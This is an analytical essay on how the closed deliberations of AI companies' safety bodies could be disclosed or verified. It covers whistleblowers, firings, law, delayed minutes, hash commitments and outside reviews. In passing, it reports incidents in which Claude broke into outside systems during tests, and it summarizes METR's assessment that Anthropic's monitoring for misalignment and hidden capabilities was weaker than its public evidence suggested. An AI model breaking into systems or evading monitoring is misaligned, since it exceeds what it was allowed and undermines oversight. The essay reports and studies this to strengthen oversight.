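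The two sides also disagree about timing. OpenAI said it had dealt with the 2023 breach and informed the board before Aschenbrenner joined, whereas he describes an incident from his time there. They may be talking about different events. Management did tell the directors about that breach, so OpenAI was not keeping all its security failures from them.

Management could fairly object to an employee going straight to directors, who may not know enough to spot a mistake. A memo about security weaknesses also shouldn't circulate widely. But directors have a duty of confidentiality, so sending it to them did not take it outside the company. If the warning happened as he describes, other employees would have learned to send their concerns through management, and the board would have depended on the executives it was supposed to check to hear about them. Schuett and colleagues recommend that boards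 cultivate trusted employees to avoid this.

### The firings of October 2026

A similar dispute broke out after OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI gave no details of what each had done.

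Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator investigating the Hugging Face breach. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, he said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he communicated with METR. Wang said the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email.

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other OpenAI bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking information about OpenAI's model designs to a news site. They say the resulting article damaged their effort to get several companies to agree on limits to models that people can't monitor. A leak can therefore hurt people who share the leaker's apparent concerns. The three also mention a rumor about a "shared board-level memo", which they say OpenAI never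 raised with them.

OpenAI may have evidence that it cannot publish without exposing other employees. Outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair without that evidence, but the effect on remaining staff depends less on whether they were fair. According to the letter, if someone can lose their job for conduct that was normal last month, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". Staff who can't tell which conversations are safe will probably talk less, including to the company's own safety bodies.

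### What people can say when they leave

Employees who resign no longer have to fear dismissal, but a contract can still keep them quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticize the company. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes a Vox report saying that even acknowledging the agreement violated it. According to Quartz, documents leaked to Vox showed that the company had told departing staff they could lose shares they had already earned.

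Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign, risked nearly $2 million in shares, according to AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers. Aschenbrenner turned down close to $1 million, though he had not yet worked at OpenAI long enough to own the shares outright.

Sam Altman apologized for the threat to cancel shares and said he had not known about it. Gizmodo pointed out that he and other executives had signed documents containing such terms, although his signature doesn't prove he read them closely. OpenAI said it had never canceled anyone's earned shares, but a threat can silence people even if the company never carries it out.

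On May 23, 2024, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their shares for speaking out. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that OpenAI was releasing most of them from the clauses. It did not release those with mutual agreements, in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticize the employee. Senior people are probably more likely to negotiate such terms, so the exception may cover some of those who know the most.

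Former employees were now free to criticize OpenAI, but they still could not reveal confidential information. The following month, 13 current and former employees of AI companies tackled both restrictions in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter. They asked companies to:

- stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and stop punishing critics financially
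- provide an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization
- support a culture of open criticism
- refrain from retaliating against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed

The last request is the most contentious, because it would let an employee decide when the other routes had failed. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders distinguishes trade secrets, which a competitor could use to copy a system, from other confidential information, such as internal discussions. Under this distinction, a former employee might reveal that a company ignored a warning without revealing how its model works. Few companies would readily accept that, and in a safety body it would give the least protection to what members say.

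### Two resignations in 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI, and said the companies were more focused on beating each other than on acting responsibly (PBS, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). He gave up his equity to leave, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

Coxon also wrote that many AI executives and senior researchers moderate their language for the press, but that "I hear the same people express fear privately", as Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him. This gives some support to the claim that people are franker behind closed doors. It also shows that everyone else can be left hearing only the milder version. Coxon named nobody, so readers cannot check who said what.

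Anthropic had not issued a corporate response when TNW's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* appeared, but two of its senior researchers responded themselves. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, agreed with Coxon, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (Fortune (2026)). Samuel Marks also confirmed some of Coxon's claims. Their posts suggest that Anthropic's staff had some freedom to voice alarming opinions, though neither disclosed a confidential discussion.

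David Robinson, who led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, announced his resignation in an essay for The Atlantic on October 3. He wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI rushed between launches, leaving too little room for care. OpenAI said it kept strengthening its safety and security practices (The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026)). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) also quotes his argument that fixing problems after release "guarantees periodic failures".

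Both men had worked at these companies, so their opinions deserve weight. But neither revealed what Anthropic's trustees or OpenAI's safety committee had discussed, and as employees they may not have known. Company directors who resign know more, but they normally must still keep boardroom information confidential. Axon's advisers had more freedom and disclosed their vote before most of them resigned.

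Employees can also speak as a group, which makes it harder to single anyone out. In July 2026, more than 1,100 people at leading AI companies asked the US government to support ways of "deliberately pacing" AI development (Fortune (2026)). Korbak and colleagues report that 394 of them were from OpenAI. A petition this large shows how widespread a concern is but contains almost no inside information.

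### California's whistleblower law

The open letter's signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because they mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and many AI risks did not yet involve breaking the law. California partly addressed this concern with SB 53, an advanced AI law in force since January 2026. It protects employees who assess or manage the risk of serious AI incidents if they report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is roughly the risk of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage.

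Under California's SB 53, employees with risk-related jobs can report dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to investigate. The law does not protect them for going to a journalist. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee under California law may report a company for breaking the law, but only those with risk-related jobs have the broader right to report dangers.

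The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2025), the company gives the reporting employee monthly updates and shares reports and responses with officers and directors every quarter. Under the statute, which FindLaw reproduces, an officer or director whom the employee accuses of wrongdoing does not receive the report.

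The channel gives directors a source of information that management can't easily cut off. A researcher in Aschenbrenner's position could now use it to report a qualifying concern to the board anonymously, although someone on a small team might still be easy to identify. But safety bodies outside the company's board may not benefit. Anthropic's trustees are not its directors, so SB 53 does not require the company to send them the reports. Kolter is not a director of OpenAI's business either, but OpenAI's agreement with Delaware entitles him to whatever those directors regularly receive.

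Companies must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the danger is imminent. The office will publish anonymized summaries each year from 2027 (Fisher Phillips). The public can't use state records law to get the incident reports or whistleblower reports. Officials therefore control what outsiders see, and a summary without company names would not show whether a particular safety body had done its job.

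The arrangement depends on officials who can understand and test technical warnings. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* says the attorney general's office has announced it is hiring an AI expert. One expert would have a heavy workload if staff from several companies came forward at once.

After strong objections from opponents, lawmakers heavily edited SB 53's whistleblower provisions before passing the bill. When the San Francisco Public Press asked who was involved in the late changes, a spokesperson for the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, said the office could not answer.

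### European rules and the federal proposal

Since August 2, 2026, the European Union's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act. People can report to their employer, to national authorities or to the European Commission's AI Office, which has an anonymous online channel. The directive also protects some people who go public, for example when authorities have failed to act within the required time or when there is an imminent danger to the public interest.

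The directive also covers shareholders and board members, including non-executive ones. This matters for safety bodies because SB 53 protects employees, and most members of these bodies work elsewhere. However, each EU country applies the directive through its own law, and it is unclear how much help a director or researcher in San Francisco could get.

Congress has considered a national law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. As introduced, it would be broader than SB 53 in some respects:

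| | California's SB 53 | EU rules | Proposed federal law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Mainly employees who manage AI risks | Workers, contractors, shareholders and board members | Employees and contractors |
| What they can report | Catastrophic risks and breaches of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act | Illegal conduct, security flaws and failures to deal with serious dangers |
| Where they can report | Inside the company, the attorney general and federal authorities | Inside the company, national authorities and the AI Office, or publicly in some cases | Inside the company, federal agencies and Congress |

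The bill would bar companies from using employment contracts to make workers give up these rights. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### What shareholders can inspect

OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, and Delaware law gives shareholders a right to inspect company records. They need no minimum stake but must have a proper purpose, such as investigating mismanagement, and some credible evidence that there is something to investigate. The company can insist that they keep what they read confidential. Outsiders usually learn the contents only if a lawsuit follows, and then often with passages blacked out.

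In March 2025, Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records. Before then, courts could order a company to hand over emails if its formal records were inadequate. Shareholders can now normally get only the documents on a fixed list, which includes the minutes of board and committee meetings and the materials that directors received for their decisions. To get anything more, such as private messages between directors, they generally must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the records are essential. If a company has no minutes, a court can order it to produce the nearest equivalent.

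Who can read a safety body's records therefore depends partly on which entity the body belongs to. Anthropic's safety and risk committee is part of the company's board, so an investor with a proper purpose could ask for its minutes. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a separate entity, and records of its discussions are not company records unless the trustees send them to the company. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit parent, so shareholders in the business could probably get the committee's papers only if those papers had also gone to the business's board.

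### Lawsuits and congressional questions

Discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side can demand evidence from the other, covers much more. Lawyers can ask for emails, chats and drafts, and question witnesses under oath. *Musk v. Altman* produced Ilya Sutskever's deposition and his memo to OpenAI's directors, neither of which the company had published.

The parties and the judge control what a lawsuit reveals. They choose evidence for its bearing on a legal claim, which may have little to do with safety. Musk's lawsuit, for example, was about OpenAI's nonprofit purpose. Judges often let companies keep sensitive documents confidential, and companies usually don't have to disclose communications with lawyers for legal advice. If the parties settle early, the public may learn nothing.

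Lawmakers can ask about safety more directly. In a September 2026 letter to OpenAI about breaches by its AI agents, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked when the Safety and Security Committee was informed and what role it had played. OpenAI could answer without revealing what any member said. A senator's letter doesn't oblige a company to reply, however; that would take a subpoena from a congressional committee.

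### Does the prospect of disclosure lead bodies to write less?

People who expect lawyers to read their messages sometimes avoid leaving a record. For years, Google let employees' internal chats be deleted automatically after 24 hours, even while it faced major lawsuits. In the case brought by the game company Epic, a federal judge ruled in 2023 that Google had failed to preserve evidence and allowed the jury to assume that the missing chats would have hurt its defense. In 2024, the judge in the government's case over Google's search business wrote that he was taken aback by how far the company had gone to avoid a paper trail.

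These cases concern a company's ordinary business, so they show only that the incentive exists. Sutskever's disappearing email and WilmerHale's apparently unwritten findings, both from OpenAI, are closer examples, but fear of lawsuits may not explain either.

Sparse minutes can expose a board's directors to a lawsuit. In 2015, contaminated products from the ice cream maker Blue Bell caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. A shareholder used the right to inspect company records to obtain the board's minutes, which showed no sign of regular discussion of food safety. In 2019, Delaware's Supreme Court relied on that absence when it allowed a lawsuit against the directors to proceed. An AI company's directors therefore have good reason to record that they discussed a dangerous model.

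These pressures probably lead boards to keep minutes but make them shorter and blander. The 2025 changes to Delaware law add to the pressure, because a company with adequate formal records can usually keep its directors' emails from shareholders. Minutes that list the topics and the decision without attributing remarks protect candor fairly well, but they are much less useful for finding out whether a safety committee challenged management or merely listened to a presentation.

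Lawyers can fill some of the gaps by questioning the people who were present, but memories fade, as Sutskever's deposition almost two years after Altman's dismissal showed.

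## What can be verified without publishing deliberations?

Leaks, lawsuits and resignations reveal closed deliberations late and mostly by chance. A safety body could instead publish a limited set of facts on a schedule and keep its members' remarks private. How much this helps depends on how much outsiders can check without relying on the company's word (public verifiability) and on how easily the company or the body can evade the arrangement.

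### Rules, attendance and votes

Published governing rules show what a body may do. A lawyer can check them for an override clause or a voting threshold that makes action nearly impossible. The rules don't show whether members use their powers, and a company can publish a charter that grants broad powers while a private side agreement removes some of them. The company should therefore also state that no other agreement limits the body.

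A published record of meetings, attendance and vacancies shows whether a safety body's seats were filled and whether its members attended. With such a record, people would not have had to work out by elimination that one of the Anthropic trust's board seats was empty for months. But attendance is easy to pad, since twelve ten-minute calls count as more meetings than four full days. Padding is harder if the record also lists how long each meeting lasted and how long members had the papers beforehand.

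Vote counts without names show whether a body was divided. On a five-member committee, a 4–1 vote leaves five possible dissenters and a 3–2 vote leaves ten possible pairs of dissenters, but a 5–0 vote reveals how every member voted. Yearly totals, such as "seven dissenting votes in 20 decisions", protect members better. Neither method shows disagreements that members settle before the formal vote, as often happened at the Federal Reserve.

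### Reasons, delays and overrides

A safety body can publish a decision and its reasons with the sensitive passages removed. Readers can then test the argument, but they can't tell whether the missing passages would support it. A company might remove passages because they are embarrassing and cite security as the reason.

An outside reviewer who reads both the full and public versions of a report can check whether the redactions are justified. The nonprofit evaluator METR (2025) compared the two drafts of Anthropic's pilot risk report and found the redactions justified on balance and accurately marked. METR (2026) judged the redactions in a later report, on the model Claude Opus 4.6, against four criteria.

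Releasing minutes after a fixed delay lets people compare what members thought with what happened. The Federal Reserve waits five years to release its transcripts. That is a long time in AI, where a company may replace a model within months. A delay of one or two years would protect most launch plans, but members would be more likely to still be serving when the minutes came out. The body may also write bland minutes or cease to exist before publication.

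A duty to disclose overrides would require management to announce when it goes against the body's advice. The British government has a similar practice for spending decisions. If a minister wants to spend money in a way that a department's top civil servant considers improper, unworkable or poor value, the civil servant can ask for a written order, called a ministerial direction. The government normally publishes the exchange. In April 2022, the Home Office's top official asked for a direction on the plan to send asylum seekers to Rwanda, because there was not enough evidence that it would be value for money. The home secretary gave one, and both letters became public, but the conversations that preceded them did not.

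An AI company could adopt this almost unchanged, but its managers would probably try to talk the body out of an objection before they had to override it. The duty should therefore apply to the body's first written recommendation, even if members later withdraw it.

### Sealing the minutes with a fingerprint

If a body publishes its minutes two years late, readers may wonder whether somebody rewrote them in the meantime. A cryptographic commitment rules this out. It uses a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters called a fingerprint. SHA-256, a common standard, produces 64 characters. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to create two files with the same fingerprint.

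It would work as follows:

1. The members approve the minutes.
2. The secretary adds a long random string to the file, computes the fingerprint and publishes it.
3. After the delay, the body publishes the minutes and the random string.
4. Anyone can compute the fingerprint again. If it matches, these are the minutes that existed when the body published the fingerprint.

The random string is needed because minutes can be predictable. If a file contains only a model's name and a yes or no from each of five members, there are 2⁵, or 32, possible versions, and an outsider could fingerprint them all to see which one matches. A random string of 256 bits multiplies the number of possibilities by 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, far too many to try.

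A body can also fingerprint each section of its minutes separately, adding a different random string to each, and then fingerprint the list of fingerprints. It could later release the section on its decision and withhold the one describing a security flaw, and readers could still confirm that the released section came from the original minutes.

A matching fingerprint proves that nobody altered the minutes, but not that they were honest or complete. If the secretary left out that the chair pressured a member who had doubts, the fingerprints will still match. A dishonest body could also write a cautious and a confident version of the minutes, publish a fingerprint for each, and later reveal whichever looks better. Requiring one numbered fingerprint per meeting, in a single public log, would prevent this. An outsider such as a regulator should also hold a copy of the minutes in case the company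 refuses to release them. Fingerprints are no use if nobody writes anything down, as apparently happened with WilmerHale's findings on Sam Altman's dismissal.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

An outside reviewer gets confidential access and then reports publicly on what the evidence supports. The reviewer can assess a document's quality, which can't be judged from its fingerprint.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a section on misalignment, in which AI systems pursue aims their developers did not intend. The section makes eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage from several other kinds of misalignment. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm as low. In February its rating was very low,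 according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that section for METR in October. They relied only on the internal version of the report, which included material missing from the public one. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but they attributed that level mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

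After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, the reviewers thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They could tell the public this without describing the examples, whereas a redacted document alone would have left readers too optimistic about the monitoring.

Readers still can't tell how much weaker the monitoring was, or whether they would have drawn the same conclusion from the examples. The reviewers also could not have discovered an incident that Anthropic had left out of both versions. They assessed the company's argument, but not how its directors or trustees used it. To check a safety body in the same way, a reviewer would need its minutes and briefing papers too.

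The review also shows that a verdict alone reveals little. "METR agrees that the risk is low" would have been accurate but left out nearly everything worrying. Similarly, in May, METR (2026) had agreed with the conclusion of an earlier Anthropic report on automated research but found the report's evidence inadequate.

For this reason, Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that reviewers should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, says outsiders will have to trust that reviewers aren't lying but should not have to trust the reviewers' judgment on hard scientific questions. Publishing evidence also lets people notice when a company has hired a reviewer who is too friendly to it.

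### When most of the evidence is redacted

METR's next assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), fell well short of that standard. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR had much deeper access this time and could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could help other developers move faster. In response, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

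Readers can lose information through a small difference in wording. In its public report, Anthropic described a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, where the central estimate was just under two and Anthropic thought it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

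The public wording was true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Who chooses, pays and can silence the reviewer?

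The company being assessed chooses its evaluators. Anthropic chose METR and is also working with SecureBio and with Accenture, a consulting firm with which it announced a business partnership in December 2025. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

METR relies on donations and has long said that it does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though some have given it free access to models. This puts it in a better position than ordinary company auditors, who take payment from the companies they audit. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from Enron, more than half of it for non-audit work, and it failed to stop the fraud that destroyed both firms.

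The power to keep METR from publishing its findings has varied by project. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered four companies at once.

| Project | What the company could do | What METR told readers, or may tell them |
|---|---|---|
| Four-company study, early 2026 | Withdraw partway or redact | Which redactions mattered to its conclusions |
| Review of the misalignment section, October 2026 | Block publication or redact | That Anthropic had made no redactions |
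| Research speed assessment, November 2026 | Redact anything not already public | That Anthropic had redacted most of the best evidence |
| Terms announced in October 2026 | Redact only within narrow categories | Whether it considers the redactions justified |

A company's right to block publication does harm even when the company never uses it. Reviewers may soften a draft to get it published, and readers can't know how many reviews were never published. Jurkovic and colleagues addressed the first concern by stating that Anthropic's comments led only to minor clarifications and improvements and changed none of their conclusions.

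Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that under the new terms six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, and the categories it can redact include customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. The November assessment came out three weeks after the terms were announced, but Anthropic could still redact any non-public information in it, so the narrower redaction terms have not yet been tested in a published report.

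Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank regulators stationing examiners inside large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because a bank can't remove its examiners, while Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it assesses. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to AI company staff and that it shares a research center with some of them.

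The objection about access is right, and the October terms don't resolve it. A fixed-term contract, with a duty to announce any early end to it, would make it harder for Anthropic to withdraw access. The objection about closeness is harder to assess. METR's published criticism is sharp enough to show that it isn't a mouthpiece, but nobody can tell whether a reviewer less close to Anthropic would have been harsher.

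Even a reviewer without formal power can lead a company to find problems it had missed. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found a fourth in August while gathering material to share with METR, in transcripts that the search had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

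### Confidential reporting in aviation and hospitals

For decades, other industries have kept individual reports secret and published the lessons. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn other airlines.

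The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting program in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licenses, so NASA, which cannot punish them, began collecting the reports the following year. Analysts at NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System read each report, call the sender if anything is unclear, then remove identifying details and return the part of the form with the sender's name. NASA publishes reports in a searchable database, along with safety alerts and a monthly newsletter.

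The FAA may not use these reports to penalize anyone, except in cases involving crimes or accidents. Pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty even if the FAA learns of it another way. Cockpit recordings get similar protection. After a crash, federal investigators may publish a transcript of the relevant conversation but not the audio.

American hospitals have had a comparable system since Congress passed the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act in 2005. Hospitals can send reports of errors to outside patient safety organizations, and patients who sue generally can't obtain those reports. This confidentiality doesn't cover the patient's medical record, so a hospital can't hide a fact in the record by copying it into a confidential report.

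AI companies could adopt the same distinction by protecting what a committee member said about a test result but not the result itself. They could also send reports to an organization that has no power to punish and no stake in the product.

The anonymity of these systems would be hard to carry over to AI. A report about one flight among millions can be made anonymous, but there are only a handful of leading AI companies, so a summary of the Hugging Face break-in would point to OpenAI even without its name. The anonymized incident summaries due under California's SB 53 will have the same problem. The focus of these systems would also be hard to carry over, because both deal mainly with mistakes by people doing the work rather than decisions by people at the top, such as overruling a safety committee.

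Voluntary reporting also misses many incidents. In 2012, the inspector general of the US health department found that hospitals' reporting systems had captured only about 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients. Published lessons can be useful even if they don't show how often things go wrong.

### A one-page record of a release decision

Several of these methods fit on one page. Suppose a fictional company's five-seat safety committee publishes the following record when the company releases a model:

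| Item | Entry | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Seats | Five, one of them vacant since March 3 | Checkable if members' names are public |
| Voting rule | A release needs three votes, whatever the attendance | Checkable against the charter |
| Meetings | May 6 and 13, two hours each, all four members present | Taken on trust |
| Testing | Six weeks planned, as announced in January; four completed | Plan checkable; time completed taken on trust |
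| Information refused | One request, on grounds of customer privacy | Taken on trust |
| Decision | Release on June 8 with an added safeguard, 21 days later than management proposed | Release date checkable; proposed date taken on trust |
| Vote | 3–1 | Taken on trust |
| Reasons | One page, with one paragraph redacted for security | Argument checkable; evidence taken on trust |
| Overrides by management | None | Taken on trust |
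| Minutes | Fingerprint published on May 14; minutes due in two years | Checkable in two years |
| Outside reviewer | Read the full file and says the redacted paragraph does not change the conclusion | Statement checkable with the reviewer; judgment taken on trust |

Readers have to take most of the record on trust, but it includes some details they can follow up. The release passed with the minimum three votes. One more dissent would have stopped it, because the vacancy left no fifth member who might have supplied the third vote. Testing was two weeks shorter than planned. A journalist could ask about both points, though the record doesn't include quotations or show who dissented.

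The testing entry adapts an idea from *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025), which proposes that companies announce, before training a model, who will test it and how many weeks the testers will have. Anyone can later compare the plan with what the company did.

The entries that readers must take on trust are specific enough that a committee member, an employee or the reviewer could contradict them. They would be more credible if lying in them were illegal. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposed making it illegal for a company to lie about whether it follows its published safety framework, and California has since banned materially false statements of this kind.

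A record tied to releases would miss models that a company uses only internally. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect the most advanced systems to be used inside companies first, and perhaps only there. They recommend that a dedicated board oversee internal use, and that cleared staff and government agencies receive safety documents before that use begins. A company could complete the same one-page record at that point and publish it later.

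### Security, competitors, lawsuits and box-ticking

Every outsider with access is another target for thieves. METR (2026) reported two security incidents of its own. In March, attackers stole a key and used it to run up charges on publicly available models. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point METR had exposed by accident. METR believes neither group obtained sensitive information, but it called both incidents near misses. Reviewers who work on the company's laptops have less need to keep copies elsewhere, so the October terms may reduce this risk. Belfield suggests telling the public only whether security measures are adequate and giving governments the details. The attorneys general already have this kind of access to OpenAI.

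Concern about competitors is a good reason to redact training methods, but a poor reason to withhold attendance, vote totals or the fact that a delay occurred. Cotra also points out that companies learn about one another's safety work mainly from what they publish, so some disclosure to rivals is beneficial.

Lawyers could use a release record against the company, especially the entry about shortened testing. Legal protection like the hospitals' would help if it covered the discussion but not the test results. Without it, a company's lawyers would probably cut the reasons down to a sentence. But keeping no record is also risky, as Blue Bell's directors found.

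Box-ticking may be the hardest problem to prevent. A committee can hold every meeting, fill in every line of its records and approve everything, and the items that are easiest to check, such as attendance, are the weakest evidence that anyone asked a difficult question. Cotra warns that companies' current claims about losing control of AI are mostly too vague to verify, so a neat record could make a poorly understood risk look settled. To counter box-ticking, a reviewer could pick a few decisions at random each year, without warning, read everything the committee read, and report how often the committee's questions had changed what the company did.
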